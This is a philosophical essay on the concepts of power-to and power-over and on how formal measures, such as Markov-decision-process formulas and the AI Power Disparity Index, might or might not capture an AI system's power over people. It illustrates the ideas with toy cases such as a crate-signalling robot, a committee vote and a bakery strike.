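# Power to act and power over people: which of the two formal measures of AI power capture

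## Two meanings of "power" and an example to test measures on

Social and political theorists have never agreed on what power is. In its widest use, the word applies to almost anything that has effects. *Power* (Vinten, 2025), a short survey of how people use the word, lists the power of an acid to dissolve metal and of a storm to destroy a village alongside the power of politicians and chief executives. For people and anything else that pursues goals, two meanings matter most. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not other agents are involved, such as the ability of a carpenter with a good workshop to make furniture. Power-over is an agent's ability to get other agents to do what they would not otherwise do, such as a sergeant's power over a platoon.

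Since the 2000s, AI researchers have proposed several formulas for power, some to make machines more capable and others out of worry that machines will gain too much power. An AI system might become able to do a great deal, or it might gain control over people, and a formula that measures one kind of power could miss the other. Finding out which kind a formula measures requires an example in which a system has one without the other.

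### The definitions

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of power-to in 1651. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that a man's power is his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, are what he called instrumental: a person gains them through natural gifts or luck and then uses them to gain more. Hobbes counted other people as means because their strength joins one's own: "To have servants, is power; to have friends, is power". The greatest human power, on his account, is that of a commonwealth, in which most men have consented to put their powers at the disposal of a single will. His definition doesn't distinguish servants from strength or riches, since all of them are means to some good.

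Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), reached a similar view in 1972 through etymology. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able", and Pitkin concluded that power is whatever makes somebody able to do something. Peter Morriss (2002) defined power as a capacity "to effect outcomes", where an outcome is any state of affairs. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) treats this as the model modern statement of the idea. Unlike Hobbes's definition, Morriss's doesn't refer to an "apparent good", so one can ask what an agent is able to bring about without first asking what it wants. The formal measures differ on whether they require knowing what the agent wants.

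The other tradition begins from relations between people. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He found this too broad for sociology, since almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will. He also defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. They may obey for reasons ranging from habit to calculated advantage, but they must be at least minimally willing.

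In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition of power that later writers quote most. On his definition, one party, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he orders them to turn at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead, and they turn.

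Dahl granted that ordinary speech allows for power over animals and objects, but he confined the concept to relations among human beings, singly or in groups, because "we shall have our hands full" with those. A conveyor belt therefore cannot be B and, strictly, a robot cannot be A either. To study the power of AI systems over people, we have to let A be an AI system while still requiring B to be a person or a group of people.

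Abizadeh calls these the "two great, rival conceptions" of power in modern thought and points out that Hobbes's writings contain both. In 1640, eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that power is simply the excess of one man's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Philosophers still dispute whether one conception reduces to the other, but everyday cases are enough to tell the two apart in practice.

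### A hermit, a guard and a ruler

A hermit with an axe, a saw and a sack of seed can build a cabin, clear a field and get through the winter. The hermit has a fair amount of power-to but no power-over, because nobody does anything on the hermit's orders.

A prison guard is close to the reverse of the hermit. The guard decides when a prisoner eats, when he walks in the yard and when his light goes out, and can enforce all of it against his will. In *The Forms of Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell separated power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human life. He then sorted power over human beings by how it works on them: direct physical power over the body, as in imprisonment; rewards and punishments used as inducements, as when an employer gives or withholds a job; and influence on opinion. The guard's power over the prisoner is about as complete as one person's power over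 another can be. But the guard did not choose the sentence, cannot shorten it, and can change very little outside the cell block. Whether the guard is more powerful than the hermit depends on which kind of power is meant.

Some rulers can command people but achieve little. Suppose a king orders his physicians to end a plague, and they obey, but people go on dying. Historical examples are less clear-cut. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished a state elite's despotic power, the range of things it can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society, from the state's infrastructural power, its capacity to carry out decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor in principle owned the whole country and could do as he liked with anyone in it. Mann called such rulers "Red Queens" because they could have anyone nearby beheaded on a whim but had trouble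 reaching anyone out of sight. Modern democracies have less despotic power and more infrastructural power. Their leaders do not dare to kill or openly rob their opponents, yet the state can tax income at its source, which no state before about 1850 could do.

Mann's two terms do not exactly match power-over and power-to. Infrastructural power includes a great deal of control over people, because it works through tax inspectors and police officers and affects everyone's life. The emperor was also weak partly because distant subjects could get away with disobeying him, which is a shortage of power-over as well as power-to. The plague example separates the two more clearly, because everyone obeys and the outcome still does not happen.

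Even the king has some power-to, because he brought about an outcome when he got physicians to work through the night. On these definitions, an agent can have power-to without power-over, like the hermit, but hardly the reverse. The guard and the king show that an agent can have a lot of one and only a little of the other.

### Why anyone wanted a number

Russell thought power was a quantity and defined it as "the production of intended effects". He thought it was easy to say, roughly, that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few. But he also described two artists who both want to paint good pictures and get rich, where one only paints good pictures and the other only gets rich. He saw no way to work out which of them has more power.

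Dahl found the same problem with power over people. He could get each of ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability on a single scale, so he thought any answer about whether he or the police had more power would be arbitrary unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable.

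AI researchers had reasons to define power mathematically. A learning system learns to increase whatever number its designers choose, so a designer who wants a robot to keep its options open, even when it has no particular task, needs a formula for this to use as a reward. Someone who wants a system to do its job without gathering more power than the job requires also needs a formula, to subtract as a penalty. A definition is needed to test a prediction, too. Many people who write about AI risk suspect that systems with very different goals would all tend to gain power, since power helps with most goals. Proving or refuting this mathematically requires a definition of power that applies to a mathematical model of an agent.

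### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the agent as whatever learns and makes the decisions. The environment is what the agent interacts with, "comprising everything outside the agent", so it includes other people as well as the floor and the weather.

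Rose-Hulman's *The Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020), a set of lecture slides based on the same book, describes the interaction as a loop in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks one of the actions available in that state. One step later it receives a numerical reward and a new state, and the loop repeats.

The next state may depend partly on chance, so the model needs transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* specifies a finite MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Each state should summarize everything in the past that affects what happens next, which is the Markov property that gives the model its name. For instance, if a machine works worse after its thousandth load, the state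 has to include a count of the loads.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. The agent can do better or worse by changing its policy, but the transition probabilities, which describe the world, stay fixed.

### The crate

In a very small example MDP, a robot stands in a warehouse in front of a crate that will end up on either the left or the right side of the room. The robot cannot lift anything and can only send a signal, "left" or "right". There are three states (crate waiting, crate on the left, crate on the right) and, while the crate waits, two actions. The episode ends after one move.

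In the machine version, the signal goes to a conveyor, which puts the crate on the signalled side with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it misreads the signal and puts the crate on the other side.

In the person version, a worker replaces the conveyor. The worker takes the robot's signal as an order and carries the crate to the side it indicates with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the worker mishears or disobeys, and the crate goes to the other side.

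The transition probabilities are these, and they are the same in both versions:

| Robot's signal | Crate ends on the left | Crate ends on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Right" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A policy here is just a choice of signal. If the designers give a reward of 1 for a crate on the left and 0 for a crate on the right, the best policy is to signal "left", whether a belt or a person moves the crate. The figure 0.9 has no special meaning. It is high enough for the signal to matter but falls short of certainty, as most real control does.

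Only the person version contains power over a person. It passes Dahl's test if we allow a robot to take the place of A. The worker very probably carries the crate left after one order and right after the other, so the order makes the difference, as it did for the drivers at the junction. The person version also fits Weber's definition of imperative control almost word for word, with 0.9 as the probability of obedience. This holds even if the worker took the job freely, because Weber considered factory discipline to be subjection to authority even though it is voluntary. It is less clear whether the robot also has power in Weber's broader sense, because the example doesn't specify what would happen if the worker seriously resisted.

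The example deliberately gives the robot the same odds of success in both versions, so that the person is the only difference between them. In a real warehouse, the odds would probably diverge over time, because workers, unlike conveyors, can quit, bargain or go slow. But if the odds differed in the example, a measure could give different results merely because one robot succeeds more often, and we couldn't tell whether the measure captures power over people.

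We can test any proposed measure of power by checking whether it gives the two versions different numbers. If the numbers are the same, the measure captures how far the robot can determine where the crate goes, but not that it does so by giving a person orders. If they differ, something about the worker has affected the result, but we still have to check whether that something is power-over.

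## Power mistaken for its use or for its means

The odds in the crate example hold while the crate is waiting, and they would hold even if the robot never sent a signal. Philosophers call a property like this dispositional, meaning that a thing has it even while it isn't showing or using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares abilities with fragility. A glass can be fragile without being broken, and a person can have the ability to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. Calling the glass fragile means that it would break if something struck it. The best-known analysis of ability has the same form, holding that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

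Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, likewise holds that to say someone has power is to say what would happen in a range of circumstances if that person used it. Power is "a potentiality, not an actuality", and it may never become actual. The distinction between having a power and using it matters more for people than for acids. If an acid touches a metal and leaves it intact, we can conclude that it has no power to dissolve that metal. But the philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) that a rational agent with everything it needs to exercise a power may choose not to.

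Kenny also described two ways philosophers have tried to explain powers away. David Hume reduced a power to its exercise when he dismissed the distinction between the two as frivolous. René Descartes tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, which reduces a power to what Kenny called its vehicle, the thing that gives rise to it. Peter Morriss and Lukes found the same mistakes in the study of politics. The exercise fallacy equates power with its use, and the vehicle fallacy equates it with the resources or properties that give rise to it. Lukes admits that the 1974 first edition of his book dealt only with the exercise of power.

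### Winning without power, and power without winning

Lukes's main example of the exercise fallacy comes from a dispute about who ran America in the 1950s. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite did, because its members held posts that let them make the big decisions, whether or not they made them. Robert Dahl replied in 1958 that nobody had tested this claim. He wrote that a proper test would take a fair sample of key political decisions on which the supposed elite disagreed with other groups, and check whether the elite regularly got its way. He then studied decisions in New Haven on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, and he concluded that the city had no ruling elite.

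Dahl's method at least made claims about elites testable. But it is narrower than his own definition of power, which concerns what A *can* get B to do, and a tally of A's wins can overstate or understate that power.

Suppose a committee of five settles ten disputes by majority vote, with one vote per member. Ann and three colleagues want the same outcome every time, and Ben wants the opposite, so Ann wins all ten disputes and Ben loses them all. If Ann had switched sides in every dispute, her former allies would still have won by three to two. A researcher who counted wins would wrongly conclude that Ann has a lot of power and Ben has none.

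The political theorist Brian Barry had terms for this, which Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. Ann's luck is 1 and her decisiveness is 0. For Barry, a person's power depends on how much opposition they could overcome, across many possible patterns of what other people want. Power indices are formulas that apply a similar idea to voting. The other four members can vote in 16 ways, and Ann's vote decides the outcome in the 6 cases where they split two against two. Ben's vote also decides the outcome in 6 of 16 cases.

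Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's idea, told New Philosopher magazine that he came to it partly by thinking about British farmers. After the Second World War they made up around 2 per cent of voters, yet both Labour and Conservative governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers. If that is right, the farmers were lucky, and their success is not evidence that they had power.

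A person can also have power without winning any observed conflict. The simplest case is someone who could win but never tries. In other cases, opponents expect to lose and so never start a fight. Dowding says society mostly runs as finance capitalists like without their having to phone anyone: "They can intervene, but they tend not to." He would test whether they have power as well as luck by looking at what happens when someone challenges their interests. If they are only lucky, they will be unable to respond.

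Lukes and Haglund think that even this test counts too much of the capitalists' success as luck. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on business as usual, without responding politically to a challenge. Dowding answers that we should distinguish deliberate action from processes that nobody directs, because stopping each takes different measures. The two sides disagree about how much of the capitalists' success to attribute to power, but neither would infer from the capitalists' inactivity that they have no power.

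People could easily mistake how an AI system has used its power for how much power it has. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments from its bank account. After a year, the logs show only payments of routine invoices, and a manager concludes that the agent has no real power over the company's money. The logs are good evidence of what the agent tends to do in ordinary conditions. But they would look the same whether the bank would block any unusual payment or let the agent empty the account. The manager has to find out what the bank would do if the agent tried to make an unusual payment.

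The crate example has the same problem. If the robot has only ever signalled "left", and the crate has gone left nine times in ten, the conveyor may be following the signal, or it may send the crate left that often whatever the signal is. The robot's record is the same in both cases, but it has power over the crate's position only in the first. Morriss gives a practical reason to care about the difference. We want to know what others are able to do partly to avoid the risk of their "doing unwelcome things to you", and a list of what they have already done is not enough for that.

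### Counting votes, money and weapons

Resources are easier to count than abilities. Because they exist before anyone uses them, measuring power by counting them avoids the exercise fallacy, but it can be badly wrong in other ways.

Votes are the clearest case because we can calculate the power they give. Suppose three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company, and a decision needs more than half the votes. No shareholder can win alone, but any two can. The owner of 2 per cent therefore has as much voting power as each of the others, despite having less than a twentieth as many votes as either of them.

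The power of money depends on how much other people have. A collector with a million dollars can buy almost anything at an auction where nobody else has more than a hundred thousand, but very little where everyone else has ten million. Indirect measures of wealth, such as GDP, are even worse measures of power. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89 per cent overnight in 2014, when statisticians revised how they calculated it. Several standard formulas for national power would imply that the country had become almost twice as powerful, though no serious scholar thought so.

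Lukes and Kitchen draw different lessons from the Vietnam War. Lukes says the United States discovered there that military superiority is not the same as power. Kitchen uses the war to illustrate the exercise fallacy, since the United States failed to achieve its goals but few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam. These claims conflict only if "power" has to mean one thing. The United States had far more power to destroy than North Vietnam did, but it may never have had the power to make North Vietnam's government give up. A count of aircraft is a fair guide to the first kind of power but a poor guide to the second.

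### Ability and ableness

Some resources affect whether an agent can use an ability without changing the ability itself. Morriss distinguished ability, what an agent could do under suitable conditions, from ableness, what it can do as things stand. The *Abilities* entry makes a similar distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has both the general and the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she still knows how to serve, so she has the general ability but lacks the specific one, or in Morriss's terms, she has the ability without the ableness.

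The distinction between ability and ableness explains how an agent can gain power without changing. If someone hands the player a racquet on a court, she gains ableness but no new skill. Likewise, an AI model that can write a valid payment order has no ableness to pay anyone until somebody connects it to a bank account. Transition probabilities describe the agent's actual surroundings, so a formula that uses them measures something closer to ableness than to ability.

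In *Ableness and ability*, Dowding (1990) argued that Morriss's distinction fails logically, although he thought a similar moral distinction was important for understanding power and liberty. His test case was a pivotal voter, such as Ann when her four colleagues split evenly. Barry had said that such a voter has power in the sense of ableness but not of ability, whereas Dowding argued that she has neither.

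This fits the definition of power that Lukes and Haglund quote from Dowding's other work. He defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. Ann becomes pivotal only because of what her colleagues happen to prefer, so for Dowding this changes her luck but not her power.

If the robot counts as an actor, Dowding's definition can distinguish the two versions of the crate example. The robot keeps its 0.9 chance of success with the conveyor, which has no preferences. The worker's preferences, however, could have been different. Suppose he follows the robot's signal in half of the possible worlds and does the reverse in the other half, with the same reliability. The robot's chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the robot could pay or punish him, the figure would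 be higher, because he would have a reason to obey whatever he thought of the order. The definition can therefore give a lower figure to the only version in which the robot has power over anyone, because control that rests on someone's goodwill is insecure.

### Dowding's defence of measuring resources

Dowding accepts that power is dispositional, but he argues that measuring it through resources need not be a mistake. Much of the argument uses the example of whisky, which has the power to make people drunk. Alcohol is the vehicle of that power, but it seems wrong to say that the alcohol *is* the power. As Kitchen says, a bottle on a shelf makes nobody drunk until somebody drinks it, and the effect then depends on the drinker's weight, experience and company.

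In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Dowding replies that the connection between whisky, alcohol and drunkenness is not accidental, because people developed alcoholic drinks for what alcohol does. Drinkers react differently, but those differences also have causes, which we can add to the description. He treats fragility similarly. We ordinarily call a thing fragile if it breaks easily at the temperatures at which we handle it, while a scientist would define its fragility relative to temperature. On this view, scientists look for the properties behind a disposition and the conditions in which those properties operate, and have little use for the disposition as an extra item.

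A joke in one of Molière's plays supports him. A doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which tells us nothing new. To explain the sleep, or to predict how strong a new batch will be, a chemist has to look at what is in the opium.

Dowding's list of resources in social life includes information, authority, reputation and the capacity to change people's incentives, whether through a threat or offer to one person or through a general measure such as a tax on salt. His example of reputation is a bullied child who never gives way, and the bully eventually loses interest. The child has few other resources, and the reputation exists only in the bully's expectations.

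Dowding's 2008 paper claims that the vehicle fallacy "is not a fallacy if resources are measured relationally". The power that money gives someone, for instance, depends on how money is distributed. In the shareholder example, we can infer almost nothing about the smallest shareholder's power from their 2 per cent stake alone. If we also know that the other two hold 49 per cent each and that a simple majority wins, we can work out that all three have equal power without observing any votes.

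The reply succeeds as a defence of a method. If we know enough about an agent's resources, everyone else's resources and the rules, we can often calculate what the agent is able to do. Lukes himself allows that counting resources can be a clue to where power lies. But Dowding's method now goes beyond the simple counting that Morriss and Lukes attacked. He is even willing to count the rules of the game as resources, which most resource measures in practice don't do.

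The reply is less successful as an argument that power is nothing more than resources. The same power can rest on different things. In the crate example, a conveyor gives the robot the same odds as an obedient worker. We also need some idea of power to know which properties to measure. Nobody measures shareholders' heights, for example, because height makes no difference to what they can get the company to do. Pansardi, a political scientist, also criticises Dowding for reducing power to resources and argues that we still need a concept of power. In his response to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, Dowding defends power as a simple notion that picks out different things in different contexts. That is compatible with measuring power through resources, as long as we first specify what it is a power to do.

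### Compute, users and an index of AI power

An AI company's computing power, money and users are vehicles, the means by which it has power. If every leading company doubles its stock of chips in a year, each can train larger models, but none gains an advantage over the others. A company with a hundred million users who could switch to a rival in a minute may have less power over them than a company with one million users who cannot export their records. Measuring either company's power by its number of users would be an example of the vehicle fallacy.

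Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), try to avoid this. They propose an index of how power is shifting between four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. All four consist of people, so the index concerns power over AI and through AI, and AI systems themselves are not among the powerful. Following Dahl, they describe the power of each actor A over another actor B by six components:

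| Component | What it covers | Resource or ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | What A can draw on, such as data or money | Resource |
| Means | How A can use its bases, such as by passing a law | Link between the two |
| Scope | Which parts of B's behaviour A can affect | Ability |
| Degree | How far A can change the probability that B acts in a given way | Ability |
| Cost to A | How expensive it is for A to influence B | Limit on ability |
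| Cost to B | How expensive it is for B to comply | Limit on ability |

As written, the index covers both resources and abilities. Kim and colleagues list the reduction of power to resources among the common errors in measuring it, and they call bases "inert and passive" by themselves. Their definition of degree also avoids the exercise fallacy, because it concerns what A *can* do to B's behaviour, even though they say they are limiting themselves to episodic power, meaning power as people exercise it. If the index admitted robots as actors, the degree of the robot's power over the worker would be 0.8 whether or not it ever sent a signal, because its choice of signal can change the probability that he carries the crate left from 0.1 to 0.9.

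The index has no measurements yet. Kim and colleagues want a panel of experts to choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews. Their preliminary judgement is that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, because hardware has become cheaper, private investment has grown and highly capable models are widely available. They describe all of these as changes in bases, so for now their conclusion about power rests only on evidence about resources.

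The conclusion may well be true, but this evidence doesn't establish it, even by Dowding's more generous standard. Universities, governments and campaign groups can also use cheaper hardware and widely available models, which could narrow the gap as easily as widen it. Growing private investment is better evidence, since much of the money goes to technology companies. Showing that these companies have gained power over governments would still require an estimate of how much, such as how much more likely a legislature is to drop a bill when the companies oppose it.

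## Whether power over people is a kind of power to bring about outcomes

A company that can get a legislature to drop a bill has power over the legislators, and it also has the power to bring about an outcome, the bill's failure. Perhaps these are the same ability described in two ways, and power over people is just the power to bring about outcomes that consist of other people doing something. A formula for the power to bring about outcomes would then seem to cover power over people as well.

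Theorists have argued about this for decades. Some say that power-over is a kind of power-to, and others say that all social power is power-over. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg treat the two as different concepts, while Pamela Pansardi sees them as two aspects of a single concept. Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "power", but some of the arguments matter to anyone who wants to measure power.

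### The case for a species

Power-over is a kind of power-to. If A has power over B in Dahl's sense, A can get B to do something. B's doing it is an outcome, since Morriss counts any state of affairs as one, so anyone with power over B can bring about at least one outcome. The hermit shows that the converse is false, because he can bring about outcomes without having power over anyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the feminist philosopher Amy Allen and Lukes, in his later work, both define power-over as a particular capacity, that of imposing one's will on others. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, likewise defines power by what an agent can voluntarily determine, and lists shaping social relations as one kind of outcome among others.

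Dowding, as Lukes and Haglund explain, calls the broader kind of power outcome power, "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes". Social power is the ability to do this by acting "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors", so whoever has social power also has outcome power. In Allen's version, the outcome is that other people do what the powerful person wants, whereas Dowding's social power can bring about any outcome, with other people as the means. For example, a landowner who pays a builder to put up a wall uses social power to get the wall.

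Dowding's wording leaves out some things that most people would call power over others. A guard who carries a struggling prisoner back to his cell has not changed the prisoner's incentives, so this is outcome power but not social power. Russell, however, classed this sort of force as power over human beings. Lukes and Haglund object to the word "deliberately". They write that racist attitudes in the American South kept striking white workers from joining with black workers against mining companies. The companies benefited from that division whether or not they set out to create it, and Lukes and Haglund think such cases can still involve power. So two people can agree that power-over is a kind of power-to and still disagree about which cases count as power-over.

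Some cases also suggest that power-over depends on the idea of an outcome. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by a thief who would otherwise have left him alone. In another case, a would-be leader orders a crowd to march, and the crowd loudly refuses. Each has caused others to do something they would not otherwise have done, but neither has exercised power over anyone. Abizadeh's explanation is that neither wanted what happened. If the man had been a police officer trying to catch the thief, he would have exercised power over the thief by taking out his wallet.

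Abizadeh determines what power a person has, as opposed to what power they have used, by asking whether an outcome would come about if the person favoured it. The person need not favour it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. The same test applies to power over a boulder, as one would expect if power over people is a kind of power to bring about outcomes.

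### Is all social power power over others?

Dahl started from relations between people, and so did the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that we speak of mechanisms of power only insofar as we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". The hermit is not a counterexample to this tradition, because its claim is about social power and a hermit's skill with an axe is not social.

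Lukes once defined power as power over people. In 1974 he compared three accounts of power. Dahl looked at who wins open disputes, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep disputes off the agenda, and Lukes added the power to shape what people want. He thought all three accounts rested on the idea that exercising power over people means affecting them in a way that goes against their interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he resisted defining power as power-to because he thought this hides "the conflictual aspect of power", which he believed is what we care about most when we decide to study power.

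That is a good reason to study power-over, but it does not show that other social power reduces to it. Someone can study only power-over and still accept that other kinds of social power exist. By 2005 Lukes had changed his mind and treated power-over as derivative.

To refute the tradition, we need a case of social power in which nobody has power over anybody. Suppose ten neighbours raise a barn that none of them could raise alone. Hannah Arendt had such cases in mind when she defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". A follower of Dahl could reply that the neighbours do have power over each other, since each would have stayed at home if the others had. But then everyone has the same power over everyone else, whereas Abizadeh describes the tradition as treating power as asymmetrical. The reply keeps the term "power over" but gives up the asymmetry, which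 is most of what made power-over worth singling out.

Arendt's definition has the opposite fault, an equally serious one. Jürgen Habermas complained that it excludes strategic power, the power to impose one's will on somebody else. The definition can describe the barn-raising but not the prison guard's power over inmates.

### Two concepts, or two aspects of one

Pitkin and Wartenberg think it is a mistake to look for a single account that covers both power-to and power-over. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, says the two are usually separated on the ground that power-over is a relation between people, whereas power-to is a disposition of one agent.

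This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a property can be both a disposition and a relation. Salt's solubility in water is a disposition of the salt, and it also relates salt to water. Similarly, a policeman whose orders drivers would obey has power over them before he gives any order. Power over people can therefore be an ability that one agent has, even though it relates two agents.

A better reason for separating the concepts is that some people get their way without doing anything. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out, and a prophet whose admirers serve her wishes before she is conscious of them. The godfather could still give orders if his men guessed wrong. The prophet does not act and, at the moment when her followers serve her, has nothing in mind to act on. If power-to means an ability that works through one's own actions,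 her hold over her followers falls partly outside it. Barry and Dowding would call it luck. Abizadeh calls it elicitory power and counts it as a power to bring about outcomes by defining the power of agents, at its core, as the capacity to obtain what one might want. Power over people that works through orders, threats and offers fits the narrower definition of power-to, but elicitory power fits only if "bring about" is read broadly.

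Pansardi argues that power-to is itself a social relation. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes her as writing that "power to and power over refer to the same social facts", and the quoted passage describes both as changing someone's incentives and obtaining an outcome. On this view, one can describe a single event by what the agent obtained or by whom the agent influenced.

The claim is most convincing for actions that seem to need no one else. For example, whether I can build myself a hut depends on who owns the land and whether the owner, the neighbours and the police will let me. Morriss (2012), in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that people depend on each other in this way and thinks the point is important. He illustrates it in a note with Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday*, where Friday's fellow islanders cannot understand why the English, who live in a cold country,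 pay for a place to live when they could build huts. But he takes this dependence to be a fact about the world, not about the concept of power. Most of what we can do depends on others, but it still makes sense to ask what someone could do alone, and if they could do quite a lot, "power" still refers to an ability.

He also wants a narrower definition of power-over, and he points out that it is difficult to add up. You might have enough money to buy B's car or C's car but not both. Your power-to is simple to state, since you can get either car, but it is much less clear how much power you have over B.

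Pansardi replied that a relational reading better fits how social and political theorists use the word. That may be true even if Morriss is right about the word in general. Morriss's reading is more useful for measuring the power of AI systems, because researchers often test their formulas on a single agent in an otherwise empty maze, where the agent has abilities but no social relations. Pansardi's argument is still a useful warning about real systems, whose abilities depend on people continuing to supply electricity and permissions. But a system can depend on people's cooperation without being able to make them cooperate, so this dependence does not turn all power-to into power-over.

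### Abizadeh's analysis and a strike

Abizadeh agrees with those who define power in terms of outcomes, but includes other people in the definition. Within a given social structure, an agent's social power is its capacity to bring about outcomes O with the help of some agents, X, and despite the resistance of others, Y. Either X or Y may be empty. For example, Y is empty when someone raises a barn with willing neighbours and nobody resists, and X is empty when someone wins a fight alone.

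Suppose forty bakers at a large bakery strike for higher pay. The owner wants to keep producing bread at the old wage, so he hires strike-breakers. One of them, Carl, has rent to pay and no other work. The outcome O is bread produced at the old wage, X is Carl and the other strike-breakers, and Y is the strikers. The structure includes the law on strikes. If a new law banned owners from replacing strikers, this owner would lose much of his power, although neither he nor the bakers had changed.

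Real strikes depend on the structure in the same way. Lukes and Haglund note that workers in the United States find it hard to form unions partly because the law gives them little protection from dismissal and companies that break it face mild penalties. Companies can also afford to prolong a dispute until the workers run out of resources. The state can also penalize strikers, as when President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s.

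The union's power has the same form, but the outcome is higher pay, and the owner is now among those who resist. Abizadeh distinguishes three ways people can have power with others: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. The bakers who walk out together are acting jointly. Delivery drivers who stay away because each expects the others to do so might be coordinating strategically. Customers who go to another shop only because the queue is shorter might help the union without any strategic coordination.

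Abizadeh uses the analysis to explain why so many theorists came to think that all social power is power-over. Later writers took up Weber's phrase "despite resistance", assumed that social power always involves a capacity to overcome resistance, and confused this capacity with power over people. The two are distinct, as the bakery example shows. The owner keeps the ovens running despite the strikers' resistance, but he has not got the strikers to do anything. Carl offers no resistance, yet the owner has power over him, because Carl gets up at three in the morning and bakes on the owner's orders, which he would not otherwise do. A sociologist who looked only for overcome resistance would count the strikers as subject to the owner's power and overlook Carl.

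Carl is also one of the owner's helpers, and he helps because the owner has power over him. Abizadeh holds that power with people and power over them can go together and that each can ground the other. If the strikers run out of money and go back at the old wage, the owner will have got them to do what they did not want to do, with Carl's help.

### Kolodny's partners and patients

The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) objects in *Partners and Patients* that this analysis is too broad because it makes all the power of agents social. The hermit example shows how this could happen. If X and Y can both be empty, the formula covers the hermit's capacity to fell a tree with nobody's help and against nobody's resistance.

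Abizadeh could answer that the social structure makes a power social, but this would make almost every power social, which is close to Kolodny's complaint. In the 2025 paper, Abizadeh observes that, in a social context, even the power to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to prevent it, for instance because of who owns the boulders.

Kolodny proposes instead that an agent's social power over an outcome is its capacity to bring about the outcome with the assistance of X, "thereby affecting patients Y". X are the partners who help, and Y are the people the outcome affects. This definition no longer includes resistance. The hermit is no longer a problem for it, as long as it requires the outcome to affect somebody.

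At the bakery, the strike-breakers are still the owner's partners. His patients include the strikers, their families, and the café next door, which has lost its lunchtime trade. If the bakers are too discouraged to keep resisting after two months, the owner's power to hold down their pay still affects them as much as before, so they are still patients. But on Abizadeh's wording, they seem to no longer belong to Y, at the very point when the owner's position is strongest.

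Abizadeh has a reply: power depends on what would happen, so Y could include people whose resistance the owner would overcome if they offered any. That brings the discouraged bakers back into Y, but not people who would never want to resist, such as customers who like cheap bread. Kolodny's definition can include them too. This is an advantage if we want to identify everyone a power affects, since power can be good for those people, as a parent's often is.

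However, neither analysis has a separate category for people the agent has power over. The café owner is a patient, but nobody at the bakery tells her what to do. Carl is a partner, but a friend of the bakery owner who came in to bake for fun would be one too. To distinguish Carl from the friend, we have to ask why each of them is helping and what the bakery owner could get them to do even if they would rather not.

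The table applies both analyses to the bakery owner, the hermit and the two versions of the crate example.

| Agent and outcome | Who helps | Who resists (Abizadeh) | Whom it affects (Kolodny) | Whom the agent has power over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit fells a tree | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
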